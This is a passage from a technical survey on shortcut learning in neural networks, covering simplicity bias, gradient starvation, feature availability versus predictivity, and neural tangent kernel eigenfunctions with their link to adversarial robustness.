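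The definition of usefulness scales features, so a pattern that changes pixels by 64 brightness steps can have the same ρ as one that changes them by a single step. But a network trains on the pixels as they are, and gradient descent is sensitive to the size of its inputs, so the feature with the highest ρ may not be the one the network learns.

### Easy features against hard ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures that each show one shape in one colour and one texture. They fitted a linear classifier to the upper-layer activations of untrained networks to see which properties they could decode. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

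They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties both determined the label perfectly. When the two were colour and shape, the linear classifier could decode colour almost perfectly from a trained AlexNet (an early convolutional network), but it decoded shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. When the two were shape and texture, it decoded shape better. In both cases, the property that was easier to decode before training was also easier to decode afterwards, and the same was true of a ResNet-50. This order is specific to these pictures, since the ImageNet networks that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested relied more on texture than on shape.

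A second experiment directly measured which feature a network used. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 contained a hard feature, which requires an XOR. Like the product of two coin flips, an XOR is something no weighted sum of the inputs can compute. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%. After training a small network, they tested it on data in which only one of the two features still predicted the label.

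When the easy feature matched 80% of the labels, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. This is a mistake if the two features err independently, because the hard feature is then right more than twice as often as the easy one when they disagree. The best classifier would therefore ignore the easy feature. The network did rely on the hard feature when the easy one predicted little, so it was able to learn the hard feature from the same 256 training examples.

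Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme preference in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They define a feature's simplicity without reference to a trained network, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. In their synthetic data, a "feature" is one coordinate of the input. A linear coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates them. In a 5-slab coordinate, the classes alternate over five intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds. The raw value of a 5-slab coordinate need not correlate with the label, but the function that returns +1 in one class's intervals and −1 in the other's has a usefulness of 1, as does the sign of the linear coordinate.

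Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with one linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates. To see which coordinates a network used, they shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label but keeps its distribution. Shuffling all the slab coordinates at once did not change accuracy, while shuffling the linear one reduced it to chance. When they removed the linear coordinate from the training data, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so neither the architecture nor the amount of data had prevented the networks from learning them before.

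The preference persisted when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In another dataset, the linear coordinate carried no information for 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while several 7-slab coordinates each predicted the label perfectly. Networks of six different sizes still relied only on the linear coordinate and got 94% to 95% of the test examples right. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, presumably because they had memorised many of the examples for which the linear coordinate was uninformative instead of learning a slab.

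Something similar happened with images that showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use.

This tendency to learn simple functions is called simplicity bias. Researchers had usually credited it with helping networks to generalise, but Shah and colleagues showed that it can also reduce accuracy on data from the training distribution. The evidence comes from constructed data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier studies used such data because they had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. In natural photographs, nobody can count how many straight pieces a function would need to compute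 "has ears".

### How fitting one feature removes the gradient for another

Networks learn easy features first and may not learn the hard ones afterwards. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Gradient Starvation*. The term comes from Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), who used it in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for a related effect, in which features that occur in most examples slow down the learning of rarer ones.

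The mechanism follows from the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. Let m be the network's output multiplied by the label, so that m is large when the network is confidently right. The loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example's push on the parameters is proportional to

1/(1 + eᵐ).

At the start of training, m is near zero and this factor is 0.5. Suppose the network then learns to use colour, and m rises to 5 on an example where colour gives the right answer. The factor falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The shape in that example still predicts the label as well as before, but the example now hardly changes any parameter, including those that could have detected the shape. Only examples where colour gives the wrong answer still have much influence, and there may be few of them.

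Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for networks in the lazy regime, where the output is practically a linear function of the parameters. They call a direction in parameter space a feature, and its strength measures how much the network's outputs vary along that direction. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They show that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two are weakly coupled through the training examples.

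In a two-dimensional example, the classes form two interlocking curves, and a network normally learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When Pezeshki and colleagues moved the classes apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay and several other standard adjustments didn't restore the curved boundary.

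They also tested a remedy that penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This stops m from growing too far, so examples keep contributing to the gradient. In the test, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured images. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and the penalty gave 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The penalised network still learned colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, and it also learned shape.

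This result supports the proposed mechanism but is weaker evidence against an explanation based on usefulness than it seems. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time in training and colour was the better predictor. An optimal classifier for the training distribution would also have followed colour whenever the two disagreed. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the methods with access to the test data, as they acknowledge. The penalty may not be enough in general, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that a shortcut can still dominate in linear networks with a penalty of this kind.

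### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues object that the notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature. They built datasets in which they could set the two independently.

Each example starts with a label y and two of the Gaussian features described earlier, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Given the label, they have a correlation of 0.6. The sign accuracy p is always 0.9 for the core feature and usually lower for the shortcut. The two numbers then go into an input with 100 coordinates:

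x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c.

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications. A larger α represents a feature that covers a wider range of values or appears in more places. The other way to vary availability is nesting, which passes one feature's contribution through several random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. The network then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

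Without nesting, a linear function of x can recover either number, so both are features of the input. Multiplying α_s by 64 changes neither p nor ρ. The best classifier's predictions also stay the same, since it can divide the corresponding weight by 64.

If the shortcut has p = 0.85, that classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut and is right 90.7% of the time. The core feature alone is right 90% of the time, so the shortcut adds very little.

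To find out what a trained model does, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of n = 900 inputs that cover all combinations of low and high z_s and z_c. Writing ŷ = 1 for a positive answer and ŷ = 0 for a negative one, they compute

reliance = (2/n)·(|Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)|).

The reliance score is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the model's score minus the best classifier's score. With p = 0.85 for the shortcut, the best classifier scores about −0.67, so a model that used both features equally would have a bias of about 0.67. A positive bias therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

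The standard model was a fully connected ReLU network with depth 8 and width 128, trained on 3,200 examples. When the two features were equally predictive (p = 0.9), it relied more on the one with the larger amplification. When the ratio of amplifications was large enough (the experiments used ratios up to 64), it could prefer a shortcut less predictive than the core feature. Networks also preferred an easily recovered feature over a deeply nested one of the same amplitude.

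Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased, using an amplification ratio of 64 and p = 0.85 for the shortcut. They also compared activation functions at a ratio of 32 with equally predictive features. Networks with ReLU or tanh units showed a clear bias even with a single hidden layer, while linear networks showed relatively little.

Learning speed alone can't explain this difference. In a linear model, gradient descent learns a feature at a rate that grows roughly with the square of its amplification, so a ratio of 64 makes the shortcut about 4,000 times faster to learn. But with enough training the model still reaches the best linear solution, so the difference in speed has no lasting effect. A kernel analysis in the same paper predicts a lasting bias for ReLU networks and none for linear ones. These networks also trained on squared error, so the bias doesn't depend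 on the cross-entropy loss in Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem.

To test the idea on images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random places in 224 × 224 pixel pictures and coloured each shape according to its feature's value. The square, which showed the core feature, had an area of 400 pixels, less than 1% of the picture. The circle was up to five times larger. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. Once the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if the square was more predictive. This may be why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object.

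Experiments on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water gave supporting evidence. The type of bird predicted the label with p = 0.99. The more predictive the background was, the more birds a ResNet-18 got wrong when the background pointed to the other class, far more than the best classifier would have. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird.

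### Whether availability only renames the preference

Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a model use a feature more than a purely statistical account would predict. Read literally, this makes it true by definition that models overuse available features. Part of their argument about the bird photographs relies on this definition. The network used the background more than its predictivity justified, so they concluded that the background must be more available.

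Their other experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers set amplification, nesting and size in the data before training. The paper calls these properties "hypothesized" availability because networks might not have responded to them, and linear networks barely did. Changing the size and colour of the backgrounds tests availability in the same way. Hermann and Lampinen's measure, taken from untrained networks, and Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces also don't depend on what the trained network ends up using.

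Some definitions of a shortcut include the model's preference for it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more, as shown by the model's performance on examples where the two conflict. This is a reasonable way to identify shortcuts, but being a shortcut in this sense can't explain why the model prefers the feature.

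Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test this most directly by measuring how hard each feature is to learn on its own and using that to predict which one a network will learn. They again used coloured handwritten digits, and added a watermark that predicts the label only for a network that has memorised many arbitrary patterns. To measure a feature's difficulty, they shuffled everything else in the training images, trained new networks on larger and larger samples, and added up the excess loss on new examples until the networks had learned the feature. The total, expressed in bits, is low for a feature that networks learn from few examples.

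A classifier that uses a feature with cost L then has a total cost of

L + N·c,

where N is the number of training examples and c is the average number of bits still needed to specify a label once the classifier has made its prediction. Marty and colleagues predict that a network will use the feature with the lowest total. Suppose colour is right 80% of the time and shape 95% of the time. Each label then costs 0.72 bits with colour and 0.29 bits with shape. If shape costs 1,000 bits more to learn, it pays off only after about 2,300 examples.

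Across datasets with different amounts of noise and different numbers of watermark patterns, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks actually changed features. This is evidence that availability is more than another name for the preference, because measuring each feature in isolation predicted which one the networks would use when both were present. However, the result comes from one small image task, and the trained networks changed features gradually rather than at a single point.

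The cost also depends on the learner, because Marty and colleagues measure it by training networks of a given kind. The same is true of other measures. In the stars and moons example from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, a location shortcut is available to a fully connected network but not to a convolutional one. Lim and colleagues measure availability by how closely a feature lines up with the leading eigenfunctions of the network's kernel, and in their linear case this alignment depends on how many training examples share the feature. Availability therefore depends on the network and its training method as well as on the function and the distribution, whereas usefulness depends only on the last two.

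### Simpler solutions at finite sample size

Marty and colleagues' formula could also explain Shah and colleagues' noisy example. The noisy linear coordinate leaves about 0.1 bits per label unexplained, since it determines 90% of the labels and carries no information about the rest. If a network needs N₀ examples to learn a slab, learning it takes up to about N₀ bits, because encoding each label until then takes at most about one bit. The slab then saves only about 0.1 bits per label, so it would become worthwhile only at around 10·N₀ examples. A dataset large enough for a network to learn the slab when it is the only feature may therefore still be too small for the network to use it over the linear coordinate. If both features predict the label perfectly, the complex one saves no bits, so the simple one is the better choice at any sample size.

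*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) gives a Bayesian argument for the same kind of trade-off. The argument uses singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of generalisation for a class of models that includes neural networks. The theory describes the posterior, a probability distribution over parameter settings after n examples, rather than the path of one network through training.

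Suppose that one region of settings surrounds a simple solution u and another surrounds a more accurate but more complex solution v. For large n, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple region is approximately

(λ_v − λ_u)·log n − (ℓ_u − ℓ_v)·n.

Here ℓ is the average loss per example, and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is lower for a solution in a broad basin, where many nearby settings do almost as well. The advantage of being simple grows only with log n, while the advantage of being accurate grows with n. The posterior therefore prefers the simple solution as long as

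n/log n < (λ_v − λ_u)/(ℓ_u − ℓ_v).

If the coefficients differ by 20 and the losses by 0.01, for example, the simple solution is preferred until there are about 19,800 training examples. Even an ideal Bayesian learner would have this preference, so it does not depend on a flaw in the training method. This explanation differs from gradient starvation, in which gradient descent fails to learn the second feature even though the training data may favour it.

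The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the threshold is only approximate. More importantly, gradient descent doesn't sample from the posterior, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the connection between the two as a hypothesis. They cite one encouraging experiment from 2025, in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, they first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, much as the posterior would as the number of examples grew.

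In that experiment, the simpler solution generalised and the complex one relied on memorisation. Marty and colleagues found the same pattern with their watermarks. Their networks used the shape of the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. The watermarks predicted the training labels better but would fail under new conditions. A preference for simple features can therefore help or harm, depending on which feature is simpler.

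### Pretrained and large models

These experiments mostly used small networks trained from scratch, so they don't show whether the preference persists in large models. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, could change the result by changing which features are easy to extract. Hermann and colleagues repeated their background experiments with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, training only a new final layer. They found that the size and clarity of the background still affected which feature the classifier used, but concluded that pretraining helped and could alter a feature's availability.

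Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that they could predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned language model from how extractable the feature was after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. These two quantities correspond closely to availability and predictivity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

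Extractability after fine-tuning is a poorer guide to which features a model uses. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that methods that discourage language models from relying on superficial cues, such as the words two sentences share, made those cues easier to extract from the models' representations. Availability therefore has to be measured before the training whose outcome it is meant to predict.

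More recent work on language models gives less direct evidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists reliance on shortcut features as an important challenge for large language models. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) notes that these models tend to follow a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a famous professor favours option C, whether or not the hint is right. The paper's own experiment uses synthetic arithmetic problems, some of which contain a number that correlates directly with the answer. Throughout training, the model was more likely to skip intermediate steps on those problems. This result is consistent with a preference for available features, but the experiment did not vary availability and predictivity separately, and a synthetic arithmetic task can't show how the preference changes with scale.

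## Features as eigenfunctions of the network's kernel

In the experiments above, researchers set a feature's availability by hand or measured it on real networks. For very wide networks, they can also calculate it from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. The kernel's eigenfunctions are features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and the eigenvalue of each one determines how fast the network learns it.

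### How the error shrinks

The derivation below follows the lecture notes of Cagnetta and colleagues. Let F(x) be the network's output and ∇F(x) its gradient with respect to the parameters θ. Training lowers the squared loss ½Σ(F(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n examples, in steps so small that we can treat time t as continuous. With learning rate η, the parameters move according to

dθ/dt = −η Σ (F(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇F(xᵢ).

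By the chain rule, the output for any input x changes at the rate ∇F(x)·dθ/dt, so

dF(x)/dt = −η Σ K(x, xᵢ)·(F(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇F(x)·∇F(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on two inputs, taken with respect to its parameters. Correcting the error on one photograph also changes the network's output on another if their gradients are similar, but not if they are perpendicular.

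So far this is exact, but K changes whenever the parameters do. To remove that complication, we linearise the network around its starting parameters θ₀:

F(x; θ) ≈ F(x; θ₀) + ∇F(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, though usually not in x. Its gradients never change, so K keeps its starting value. Suppose also that all the outputs start at zero. If K now stands for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and r for the list of errors yᵢ − F(xᵢ), then

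dr/dt = −ηKr.

The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. It therefore has n perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Taking the inner product of both sides with vᵢ gives a separate equation for each eigenvector, with the solution

vᵢ·r(t) = e^(−ηλᵢt)·(vᵢ·y).

The error along each eigenvector shrinks exponentially, and a tenth of the eigenvalue means ten times the wait. This is called spectral bias.

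Suppose two photographs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.2. With cats labelled 1 and dogs −1, the labels lie along the first eigenvector if both photographs show cats. If one shows a cat and the other a dog, the labels lie along the second, and the network takes nine times as long to fit them, because what it learns about one photograph carries over to the other.

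The linearised network approximates the real one well when the hidden layers are very wide. For one hidden layer of width m, with suitable scaling and a few technical conditions, the distance the parameters move and the change in the kernel are both at most proportional to 1/√m. Training that changes the parameters and kernel this little is said to be in the lazy regime.

### From eigenvectors to features

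An eigenvector has one number for each training image, whereas a feature needs a number for every possible input. The kernel fills the gap:

φᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ)·Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)·vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is the j-th entry of vᵢ. On a training image, φᵢ returns that image's own entry, because Kvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. On a new image, it combines the entries of the training images according to their similarity to the new one. If training continues indefinitely, the network's output becomes

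F(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)·φᵢ(x).

This has the same form as the linear classifier on a representation layer, but with the kernel's functions in place of the neurons.

Once shifted and scaled, each φᵢ is a feature with a usefulness. Suppose that the classes are equally common and the entries of vᵢ average to zero. Then the usefulness of φᵢ on the training set, ignoring its sign, is ρᵢ = |vᵢ·y|/√n. If this holds for all the eigenvectors that matter, the total squared error at time t is

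n·Σᵢ ρᵢ²·e^(−2ηλᵢt).

Predictivity and availability enter this formula separately. The usefulness ρᵢ determines how much of the error a feature can remove, and the eigenvalue λᵢ determines how quickly. Suppose one feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and an eigenvalue of 1, while another has a usefulness of 0.4 and an eigenvalue of 100. By ηt = 0.05, the network has removed more than 99.99% of the squared error along the second feature but less than 10% along the first.

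The values of ρᵢ are computed from the training set, so they partly reflect chance. With n eigenvectors for n images, the squares of the ρᵢ always add up to 1, even if the labels are random. The decomposition also isn't unique when two eigenvalues are equal. Any two perpendicular combinations of their eigenvectors are equally valid, so the kernel doesn't determine which pair is the network's real features.

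For fully connected networks, we know roughly what the eigenfunctions look like on photographs. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, studied kernels that don't change when the same rotation is applied to both inputs, which include the NTKs of these networks. On several image collections, the eigenfunctions were close to Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials, in the data's principal coordinates. The eigenvalue of such a polynomial is approximately

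c_d × (the product of the variances of its coordinates),

where d is the polynomial's degree and c_d depends on the kernel. If two coordinates each have a variance of 0.1, either one alone has an eigenvalue of 0.1·c₁ and their product has 0.01·c₂. This may be part of the reason why networks are slow to learn an XOR, which depends on a product. Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation only for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, but it held well enough on real images to predict test errors.

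Different architectures have different kernels. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that a fully connected network learns equally well when all inputs are rotated in the same way, and shuffling the pixels of every image in the same order is one such rotation. The network therefore gains nothing from neighbouring pixels being related. They describe a task in which the label depends on whether the first or the second half of the coordinates has the larger sum of squares. The number of examples a fully connected network needs for this task grows with the square of the input's size, while a convolutional network can learn it from a fixed number.

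### Robust features come early

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used these functions to look directly for robust and non-robust features. They first checked that the kernel describes how real networks fail. They calculated adversarial perturbations from the kernel alone, without the trained weights, and applied them to wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate. The perturbations eventually reduced accuracy to 0%, as did attacks on the networks themselves.

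They then computed the kernels of several infinitely wide architectures on 10,000 photographs of cars and planes from CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits. Each feature was one term of the sum above, (vᵢ·y)·φᵢ(x), so its sign served as a prediction of the label. They measured each feature's usefulness by its sign accuracy p on held-out images, rather than by ρ. To measure robustness, they attacked each feature separately with a single gradient step on the input and measured its accuracy again.

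The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many of the other features among the first 100, in both a fully connected and a convolutional kernel, predicted the class well but lost nearly all their accuracy under adversarial attack. The top features were similar across seven architectures and made some visual sense. On a photograph of a car, the fourth seemed to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. The features that were predictive but not robust looked like noise.

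Tsilivis and Kempe's standard of robustness is lenient, because they count a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack stays clearly above zero. With two classes, a feature that is right 30% of the time under attack meets this standard even though it is wrong more often than right. If it takes only the values +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues would call it non-robust. Tsilivis and Kempe's attack is also weak, since it takes only a single gradient step. Some of the features they call robust might therefore fail a stricter test, although this wouldn't explain why the fragile ones tend to come later.

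The linear case suggests a reason for the order in which features are learned. If the kernel is the inner product x·x′ and the inputs have mean zero, the eigenfunctions are projections onto the data's principal directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. By Goh's formula, an l2 adversary's effect on such a feature is proportional to 1/√λ. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn and is ten times as sensitive to the adversary.

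Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, proved a related result for NTK features in general. The formula for φᵢ contains the factor 1/λᵢ, so if a perturbation can change the kernel's values only by a limited amount, it can change the feature by at most an amount proportional to 1/λᵢ. This upper limit means that features with very large eigenvalues can't be very sensitive, but it doesn't prove that those with small eigenvalues are fragile. A stable feature may also have nothing to do with the label, and in a simplified model Singh and colleagues found that the directions learned first are robust only if they align with the signal.

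If a network learns robust features first, stopping training early should make it more robust. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. For functions of a given smoothness, the error under attack of an NTK network that stops training early can fall at the best possible rate as the dataset grows. A network that fits every training point exactly, with the smallest function that does so, is vulnerable to attack.

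Throwing away the non-robust features after training works much less well. Tsilivis and Kempe tried building classifiers from only the robust features of a kernel, but in general couldn't get useful accuracy without losing the robustness, possibly because they had tested the features one at a time. For example, an adversary might be able to reduce each of three features to 33% accuracy, with each one still right on a different third of the images. All three would count as robust by Tsilivis and Kempe's standard, but a majority vote among them would be wrong on every image.

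Singh and colleagues tried something similar on the representation layer of a real network, keeping only the ten directions per class that scored highest for robustness. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 from 1.0% to 4.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 88.5%.

### A theorem about availability

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to explain why their ReLU networks preferred more available features while their linear ones hardly did. They analysed very wide two-layer networks and made the noise within each class very small, so that the data are practically two points, m and −m, with

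m = (α_s·μ_s, α_c·μ_c).

As before, α is a feature's amplification and a larger μ makes it more predictive.

With linear units, the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue, and it is proportional to m·x. With ReLU units, the exact kernel was too difficult to analyse, so part of it was replaced with a quadratic. The approximate kernel has two eigenfunctions with non-zero eigenvalues, and those eigenvalues are equal. One eigenfunction is again proportional to m·x, and the other takes the same value at x and −x.

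They measured a network's sensitivity to a feature by multiplying that feature's amplification by a number b and seeing how the learned function changes. They measured this change by the alignment between the old and new functions, which is 1 if the two functions differ only in scale. They took derivatives of the alignment at b = 1, first for one feature and then for the other.

In the linear network, all these derivatives are the same for both features. There is only one eigenfunction, so the new function can only be a multiple of the old one, and the alignment stays at 1 whichever feature changes.

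In the ReLU network, changing b alters the mixture of the two eigenfunctions. The derivatives for the two features are equal up to the eighth order, but at the ninth, the feature with the larger product α·μ has the larger derivative. If the features are equally predictive, the network is therefore biased towards the more available one. If the shortcut has p = 0.85 and the core feature has p = 0.9, their values of μ are 1.04 and 1.28, and the network is biased towards the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the core feature's.

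The theorem gives the direction of the bias but doesn't reliably indicate its size. If changing b turns m by a small angle θ (in radians), the formulas for the two eigenfunctions imply that the alignment falls by only about θ⁸/512. Even a turn of 60 degrees lowers it only to 0.994. In the experiments, one trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but such a small effect seems unlikely to explain so strong a preference. The exponent of 8 also comes from the quadratic approximation, and the exact kernel would give a different exponent.

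### Shortcuts in clustered data

Lim and colleagues object to the assumption of tiny noise, since real images of the same kind vary a lot. They model the training data as round clusters, where cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples, spread around its centre. The shortcut agrees with the label in most of the data, so the clusters where it agrees contain many more examples than the others.

They analyse a linear network, whose kernel is the inner product. Suppose the centres are perpendicular and each has length 1, and let s be the variance within clusters in any direction, averaged over the clusters. The projection onto the centre of cluster k is then an eigenfunction with eigenvalue s + πₖ. After training with squared loss, the size of its weight in the network's output is

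πₖ/(s + πₖ).

Here are the results for a large cluster with 90% of the examples and a small one with 10%:

| Variance s | Eigenvalues (large, small) | Final weights (large, small) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40, 0.60 | 0.643, 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.91, 0.11 | 0.989, 0.909 |

More variance narrows the gap in learning speed between the two features but widens the gap in their final weights. With little variance, the network learns the large cluster's feature about eight times faster than the other, but the two end up with nearly equal weights, so a feature that the network learns quickly doesn't necessarily dominate in the end. With more variance, it learns the large cluster's feature only 2.3 times faster, but that feature ends up with almost four times the weight of the other.

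We can see how the weights affect classification by splitting each cluster into two halves with opposite centres and opposite labels, which leaves the numbers in the table unchanged. The common examples now lie around ±1 on a shortcut axis, and the rare ones around ±1 on a second axis. With a variance of 0.5, the trained network correctly classifies about 91% of the common examples but only 64% of the rare ones. Equal weights would give 84% on both.

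But equal weights would also lower the overall accuracy from 89% to 84%. The trained network is the best linear fit to its training distribution, in which the shortcut has a usefulness of 0.76 and the other feature 0.13. In this model, the feature with the larger eigenvalue is also the more predictive one. The model explains why a network depends on a shortcut that holds for most of the data. It does not explain why a network would depend on the shortcut more than its predictivity warrants, which is the bias that Hermann and colleagues measured.

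For real networks, Lim and colleagues propose a measure of availability. Let g be the list of labels, +1 or −1, that a feature would assign to a sample of training images. Its availability is

gᵀKg/(‖g‖²·‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The value is high when g lies mostly along the top eigenvectors. They take K from the network as it trains, so it can change.

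They applied the measure to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on two datasets. In Waterbirds, the network has to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each appear against the matching background. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women.

Lim and colleagues based the "shortcut labels" in these tests on the trained network's predictions for test images, not simply on the background or the person's sex. They labelled each group, such as waterbirds on land, with the network's most common prediction for that group. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. The network classified 47% of the waterbirds on land correctly, and if it had classified more than half correctly, the shortcut labels would have been identical to the true ones.

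The shortcut labels had slightly higher availability than the true labels. After 1,000 training steps with squared loss, the difference was 0.018 ± 0.008 on Waterbirds and 0.026 ± 0.009 on CelebA. With cross-entropy, the difference on Waterbirds was 0.015 ± 0.045. The network's predictions on the test set also matched the shortcut labels slightly more often than the true labels, about 83% compared with 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% compared with 95.1% on CelebA.

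This is weak evidence. The shortcut labels came from those same test answers, so the better match is built in. The two kinds of label also seem to agree on about 99% of the training images. Lim and colleagues calculated availability from 500 images at a time, so the difference depends on only about five to seven images in each calculation.

Two other experiments are more convincing. In one, the shortcut was a small patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits, and it became more available as the researchers enlarged it. The other used photographs of cats and dogs in which fur colour mostly matched the label. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the shortcut label was more available than the true one, and the network's answers followed the shortcut. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true label was more available, and its answers followed that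 label instead.

Lim and colleagues also describe two ways the measure can mislead. In their linear model, moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so the kernel's spectrum may not show what matters after training.

The other problem arises when there are several shortcuts. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Waterbirds, with the birds shrunk by 40%, made final predictions that followed the background more closely than the true label, even though the background had lower availability. The network had begun by classifying every bird as a landbird, since most of them were, and the true label was closer to that constant prediction than the background was. Subtracting the mean of g, as Ilyas and colleagues do with their features, might reduce this problem.

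### What a fixed kernel leaves out

If the kernel stays fixed, so do its features. The architecture, the starting parameters and the training inputs determine all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The labels don't affect them, so a network in the lazy regime can't develop new features to suit its task. If someone relabeled the Waterbirds photographs by background instead of by bird, the network would use the same features in the same order, and only the coefficients vᵢ·y would change.

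The kernels of ordinary networks change during training, mostly early on, but some of the theory's predictions may hold anyway. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected networks whose kernels were free to change, and the networks still learned Hermite polynomials of image data in the order the theory predicts for a fixed kernel.

Other features appear only because the kernel changes. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) studied a small network that learns to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. The trained network first computes waves such as cos(2πka/29) for each number, then combines them into waves of the sum a + b, which it uses to compute the answer.

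Lin calculated the trained network's kernel and found both sets of waves among its leading eigenvectors. The first 56 eigenvectors covered almost exactly the waves of a and b, and the next 56 covered those of a + b and a − b. The waves of a and b were there before training, but the waves of the sum were mostly missing from the corresponding eigenvectors. They emerged fastest at about the time the network began to get new sums right.

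## Feature learning as change in a network's representation

Many researchers use "feature learning" to mean that a network's hidden activations, or its kernel, end up substantially different from how they started, as the kernel of Lin's network did. A network can come to use a particular function of the input without learning features in this sense. In the lazy regime, for example, it can learn to predict from colour while its kernel stays fixed, by giving large coefficients to eigenfunctions that respond to colour. A network's activations can also change a lot without its predictions getting any better.

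### Lazy training and feature learning

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, use a constant c to move a network between the two regimes. They multiply the network's output by c and divide the learning rate by c. When c is large, a tiny change in the parameters is enough to produce the right outputs, so the gradients and the kernel hardly change. When c is small, the parameters have to move much further, and the kernel changes with them.

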